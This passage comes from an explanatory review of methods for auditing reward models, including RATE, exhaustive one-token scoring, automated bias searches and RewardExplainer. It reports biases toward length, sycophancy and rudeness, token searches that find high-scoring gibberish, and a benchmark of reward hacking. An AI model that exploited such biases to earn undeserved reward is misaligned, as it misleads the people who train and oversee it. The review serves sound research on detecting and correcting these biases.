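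For the model trained on harmlessness data, one representative example was a question about betting on dog fights. The higher-scoring response avoided answering. Its score fell when GPT-4o made it more harmful, as it should, but rose when GPT-4o inserted the phrase "the hell". A larger reward model, OffsetBias, also scored the rude version higher.

Jiang and colleagues then checked how common this was. They collected 110 evasive replies, such as "What do you mean?", and versions of them containing the rude phrase.

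| Reward model | Parameters | Rude version scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 75% |
| DeBERTa, first version | 0.4 billion | 51% |
| DeBERTa, second version | 0.4 billion | 56% |
| OffsetBias | 8 billion | 30% |
| Skywork | 8 billion | 15% |

Someone who generalised from the dog-fight example would have been wrong about OffsetBias in 70% of these cases. The second DeBERTa model, whose explanation first revealed the problem, scored the rude version higher about half the time, so rudeness probably neither raises nor lowers its scores for these replies. The rates in the table apply only to one phrase in one kind of reply.

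### Rewriting a response twice

A language model asked to change one attribute often changes others. GPT-4o, for instance, tends to correct typing errors whatever the instruction. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, developed a way to keep such accidents out of the estimate. They want to know the average effect of an attribute on the reward,

average effect = E[R(prompt, response with the attribute) − R(prompt, same response without it)].

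Comparing existing responses that have the attribute with others that lack it doesn't measure this effect, because the two groups may differ in other ways. Comparing each response with a single rewrite doesn't measure it either, because the rewrite includes the accidental changes and the original does not. RATE therefore rewrites the response twice and compares the two rewrites. For a response that has the attribute,

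estimated effect = R(second rewrite, attribute restored) − R(first rewrite, attribute removed).

If the response lacks the attribute, the first rewrite adds it, the second removes it, and the estimate is the first rewrite's score minus the second's.

In one of the paper's examples, a film review that begins with a vowel and is full of typing errors gets a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrites it to begin with a consonant and also corrects the errors, which raises the reward to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrites this version to begin with a vowel again, the reward stays at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points, whereas comparing the two rewrites gives the more plausible estimate of zero.

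Reber and colleagues prove that the accidental changes cancel on average if they do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the reward adds to the effect of everything else. The first assumption can easily fail. If asking for a more helpful response usually produces a longer one, and asking for a less helpful response produces a shorter one, the difference in length does not cancel, and the method counts it as an effect of helpfulness.

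The researchers tested RATE in two cases where they knew roughly what the answer should be. In the first, they took the reviews that began with a vowel and put typing errors into more and more of the words. The estimates from the original reviews and from single rewrites drifted away from zero, but RATE's estimates stayed close to it. In the second, they treated a sentiment classifier as a reward model and estimated the effect of length, which should be small. As they made long reviews more likely to be positive, the simple comparison changed a lot and the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly, while RATE's estimate remained stable. These tests support RATE's estimates of average effects, at least when the accidental changes resemble the ones the researchers planned for.

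On real reward models, the estimated effects of length, complexity and helpfulness were much smaller with RATE's correction than with simple comparisons. Reber and colleagues conclude that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may come mainly from biased measurement. For example, OffsetBias was meant to correct several biases of an earlier model, including length bias, but they estimate that it reduced length bias less than it first appeared to.

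Length is still a concern, however. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence in five high-quality reward models. They also found that scores depended on the order of answers and on styles associated with particular language models. Both papers can be right, since an effect can be small on average in one dataset and large on other prompts.

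RATE estimates only average effects. If an attribute adds 1 point on half the prompts and subtracts 1 on the other half, the average effect is zero, and a reader who learns only this will mispredict the effect on every prompt. Larger samples wouldn't solve this, though they are affordable (Reber and colleagues spent about $60 rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice). A researcher would have to suspect that the effect differs between groups of prompts and estimate it separately for each group.

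### Scoring every one-token answer

Christian and colleagues made the input space small enough to search completely, so they needed neither sampling nor a list of attributes. They asked, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma. They did the same for the "best" and "worst" thing ever.

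The audit covers every one-token answer to these three prompts. But a person cannot read 256,000 scores, so the paper shows the highest and lowest ones and summarises the rest with statistics. Readers could therefore miss a strange score in the middle of the list.

The highest- and lowest-scoring answers differed widely, even between models from the same developer. One model gave its highest scores mostly to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest to slurs and words about violence. Another scored "freedom" highest and gave its lowest scores mainly to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suggest that these words appear unusually often in the responses that people rejected in the training data.

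Changing one word in the prompt, so that it asked for the "worst" thing instead of the "best", did not simply reverse the ranking of answers, as someone who had learned the first ranking might expect. Many tokens scored badly on both prompts, and a few, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. On average, scores were also more sensitive to differences among positive words when the question was positive, and among negative words when it was negative.

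Christian and colleagues also claim that reward models overvalue common words. Before adjustment, more frequent words scored significantly higher in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". After they adjusted for how positive each word is, this held in two, five and eight models respectively. The effect is therefore well supported for the negative question but not for the two positive ones.

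Knowing the score of every one-token answer is also a poor guide to how longer answers score. For one model, the best single token for the "greatest" question scored 4.56, but a search among three-token answers found one that scored 9.45, the word "LIFE" with two asterisks before it and a full stop after it. The single-token scores would not lead a reader to expect this. Checking every three-token answer is impractical, because it would take more than 500 years at a million answers per second.

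Christian and colleagues therefore used an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. It can find answers with extremely high or low scores, but not necessarily the highest or lowest possible. Because the algorithm optimises the reward directly, these answers give some idea of what training on the reward might encourage. However, many are ungrammatical, and a language model would be unlikely to produce them if training kept it close to its original behaviour.

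The study also checks the reward models' rankings against people's. On a public website, 12,515 users had compared pairs of things, people and concepts drawn from Wikipedia. Their ranking had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with a reward model's, while pairs of reward models averaged 0.55. Out of roughly 7,500 items, users ranked "Black people" about 203rd, and the models ranked it 6,591st on average. The users were not a representative sample of the public, but the comparison gives some evidence of whose values the scores reflect. It does not test whether a person who studied the token rankings could predict other scores.

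### Automated searches for biases

A person who supplies the attributes can only test for biases they have thought of. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses language models instead. They repeatedly propose possible biases and then check them, according to *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

*BiasScope* (2026) describes a similar loop for language models that act as judges and choose between two responses. It has three stages:

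1. Alter a dataset with biases already known to researchers, and collect the judge's mistakes and its explanations of them.
2. Have a second language model look for new biases in this material.
3. Test the candidates, and add those that hold up to the library for the next round.

Passing such a test gives evidence that a bias is real, but a search that finds no biases does not show that a reward model is sound. The language model proposing biases may miss some, and it may share the reward model's blind spots because developers usually build reward models from language models. Researchers could estimate how much a search misses by training reward models with several deliberate biases and counting how many the search finds.

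*BiasReducer* (2026) instead looks for these sensitivities in the reward model's internal activity and edits the part of the model that produces the score.

### Training an explainer on the results of interventions

He and colleagues train a language model, RewardExplainer, to write the explanations. It reads a prompt and two responses, knows which one scored higher, and proposes "mechanisms", short descriptions of behaviour that may have earned the higher score. Training has four steps:

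1. GPT-4o writes mechanisms for 4,825 pairs of responses, and the explainer learns to imitate them.
2. For 4,000 pairs, the explainer proposes several mechanisms each.
3. Another language model adds each mechanism to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The mechanism passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it.
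4. The explainer trains on the results so that it becomes more likely to write mechanisms that pass both tests.

For the prompt "Why can cattle fly?", the proposed mechanism was that the higher-scoring response answers directly before giving context. The mechanism passed both tests. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the lower-scoring response raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03, and moving the direct answer to the end of the higher-scoring response lowered its score from 7.06 to 5.75.

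He and colleagues evaluated the explainer on 300 unseen pairs, with three mechanisms per pair. They don't specify the source of these pairs, but 100 unseen pairs in a later analysis came from the same three datasets as the training pairs. The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter explainer. "Preference predicted" is the share of mechanisms from which a language-model judge could identify the higher-scoring response.

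| Reward model | Source of the mechanisms | Passed both interventions | Preference predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | GPT-4o | 35.57% | 74.56% |
| FsfairX | Explainer after step 1 | 32.33% | 73.56% |
| FsfairX | Explainer after step 4 | 48.44% | 91.56% |
| Skywork | GPT-4o | 35.00% | 79.22% |
| Skywork | Explainer after step 1 | 27.14% | 60.78% |
| Skywork | Explainer after step 4 | 41.43% | 86.19% |
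| Mistral | GPT-4o | 38.11% | 76.89% |
| Mistral | Explainer after step 1 | 37.96% | 78.47% |
| Mistral | Explainer after step 4 | 42.86% | 86.84% |

Training on the interventions improved both measures for every reward model. He and colleagues repeated the training for Mistral with three random seeds. In each run, between 42.9% and 44.5% of mechanisms passed both interventions, and the advantage over GPT-4o was statistically significant.

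Even so, more than half of the trained explainer's mechanisms failed at least one intervention. For FsfairX, the 48.44% pass rate is 436 of all 900 mechanisms. Before editing, a language model checks that the mechanism is clearly present in one response and absent or much weaker in the other. Mechanisms that failed this check probably counted as failures, because the rate is calculated over all 900. Some of the improvement may therefore come from describing the differences between the two responses better, rather than from better identifying what the reward model responds to.

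In the same study, only 21.05% of the explanations produced for FsfairX with the method of Jiang and colleagues passed both interventions. But He and colleagues had GPT-4o read each pair of responses and choose three of the 15 attributes. Jiang and colleagues would have tested all 15 and credited only those whose rewrites flipped the preference. The low figure is therefore more a measure of GPT-4o's choices from a fixed list than of contrastive explanations as Jiang and colleagues use them.

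### What passing both interventions establishes

Requiring that adding the mechanism raises the score and removing it lowers the score gives some protection against accidental changes. Suppose the mechanism itself raises the score by t points, and the editor's unintended changes, such as correcting errors, add e points in both edits. Adding the mechanism then changes the score by t + e, and removing it changes the score by −t + e. The mechanism passes both tests only if t is greater than the size of e. RATE would cancel e on average, so it can estimate small effects that this test would reject.

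The protection fails if the two edits make different accidental changes. One prompt in the paper is "Why are waves always on land?", and the mechanism is that the response invites the user to specify the type of wave. To add this invitation, the editor replaced an irrelevant question about water waves on the moon with one about the type of wave. The score rose from −4.16 to −1.69, but removing the irrelevant question may have caused part of the rise. In a separate check on 50 pairs, two language-model judges gave this editing procedure average scores above 9 out of 10, so most edits may be cleaner than this one.

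The same example shows that a mechanism can pass while explaining little of the gap in scores, because the test counts any change in the right direction, however small. The original scores were 4.63 and −4.16, a gap of 8.78 points. Removing the invitation from the better response lowered its score by only 0.31. A reader who saw only this mechanism might think that the reward model mainly rewards follow-up questions, although the better response also corrects the false premise and explains what waves are.

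### Predicting the pair that the explanation describes

The test behind the 91.56% in the table is much narrower than a test of whether a reader could predict the reward model. According to the paper's appendix, the judge sees one mechanism at a time, together with the two responses for which the explainer wrote it, and picks the response that fits the mechanism better. The explainer already knew which response had scored higher, so a mechanism can get full marks by accurately describing that response, even if the behaviour has no effect on the score.

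For example, suppose the higher-scoring response happens to use British spelling. The mechanism "uses British spelling" would lead the judge to the right response every time, even if the reward model ignored spelling. For FsfairX, 824 of the 900 mechanisms identified the higher-scoring response, but only 436 passed both interventions, so at least 388 (43% of the 900) predicted the preference without passing both interventions.

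A test of generalisation would apply each mechanism to pairs that the explainer had not seen when writing it. The 300 test pairs were new to the explainer, so the test shows that it can write explanations for new pairs, but not that an explanation of one pair helps anyone predict another.

To find patterns that recur across pairs, He and colleagues generated mechanisms for 100 pairs scored by Mistral, grouped similar ones, and had a language model combine them into 15 general preferences. One preference is for direct answers without unnecessary commentary or digression, and another is for answers that go beyond the question to add background and wider implications. Both may be real, but a reader who knew only these two could not tell whether a brief response or an expansive one would score higher. The procedure also removed patterns specific to one task or domain, which could include faults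 an owner would want to know about. He and colleagues did not test whether the list predicts Mistral's scores.

### What 50 pairs can miss

To find biases, He and colleagues sampled 50 pairs for each reward model. They kept a pair's mechanism only if the reward model disagreed with the human preference on that pair and the mechanism passed both interventions. GPT-5.5 then combined and filtered the remaining mechanisms. For Mistral, this produced six possible biases, including padding, prestigious-sounding language and restating the user's context.

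Like random clips of the delivery robot, 50 random pairs can easily miss something rare. Only pairs on which the reward model and people disagree can reveal a bias, so the effective sample is smaller than 50. The last column of the table assumes that they disagree on a quarter of the affected pairs.

| Pairs affected by the bias | Chance that all 50 lack it | Chance that none has both the bias and a disagreement |
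|---|---|---|
| 20% | Less than 0.01% | 8% |
| 5% | 8% | 53% |
| 2% | 36% | 78% |
| 1% | 61% | 88% |

The true chance of missing a bias is even higher, because the explainer must also name the behaviour and the mechanism must pass both interventions. A sample of 50 pairs is enough to find common biases but can easily miss rare ones.

The listed biases do appear useful for correcting a reward model. He and colleagues added them to responses that people had rejected, then trained the reward models to keep scoring these responses below the preferred ones. FsfairX's score on a benchmark of reward hacking, in which a response earns a high reward without deserving it, rose from 70.22 to 77.84. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 74.77, so more data alone accounts for about 60% of the gain. On a second benchmark, which tests judging biases, the score rose from 62.59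 to 70.41, and ordinary data accounted for only a third of the gain. Skywork, which started with higher scores, improved by about 1 point on each benchmark.

### Testing these explanations with people

None of these studies tested whether people could use the explanations. Jiang and colleagues support their format partly with psychological research on how people reason about counterfactuals, including Celar and Byrne's study, but they interpreted the examples themselves. Reber and colleagues recommend that researchers check their own tool by reading the rewrites to see whether the intended attribute has changed. In the RewardExplainer study, language models read the explanations, and it is uncertain whether they rank explanations as people would.

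An experiment could give one group the 15 general preferences for Mistral and ask them which of two new responses Mistral scores higher. It would need a control group that sees no explanation, because reward models learn from human judgements. If the model agrees with a typical person on 75% of pairs, someone who knows nothing about it can get 75% right by choosing the response they like better. Random pairs would mostly test whether people's preferences match the model's, so pairs on which the model and most people disagree would be more informative. The test should also include prompts from outside the datasets used to produce the explanations, since a person might learn how the model scores film reviews or simple questions and still mispredict how it scores medical advice.
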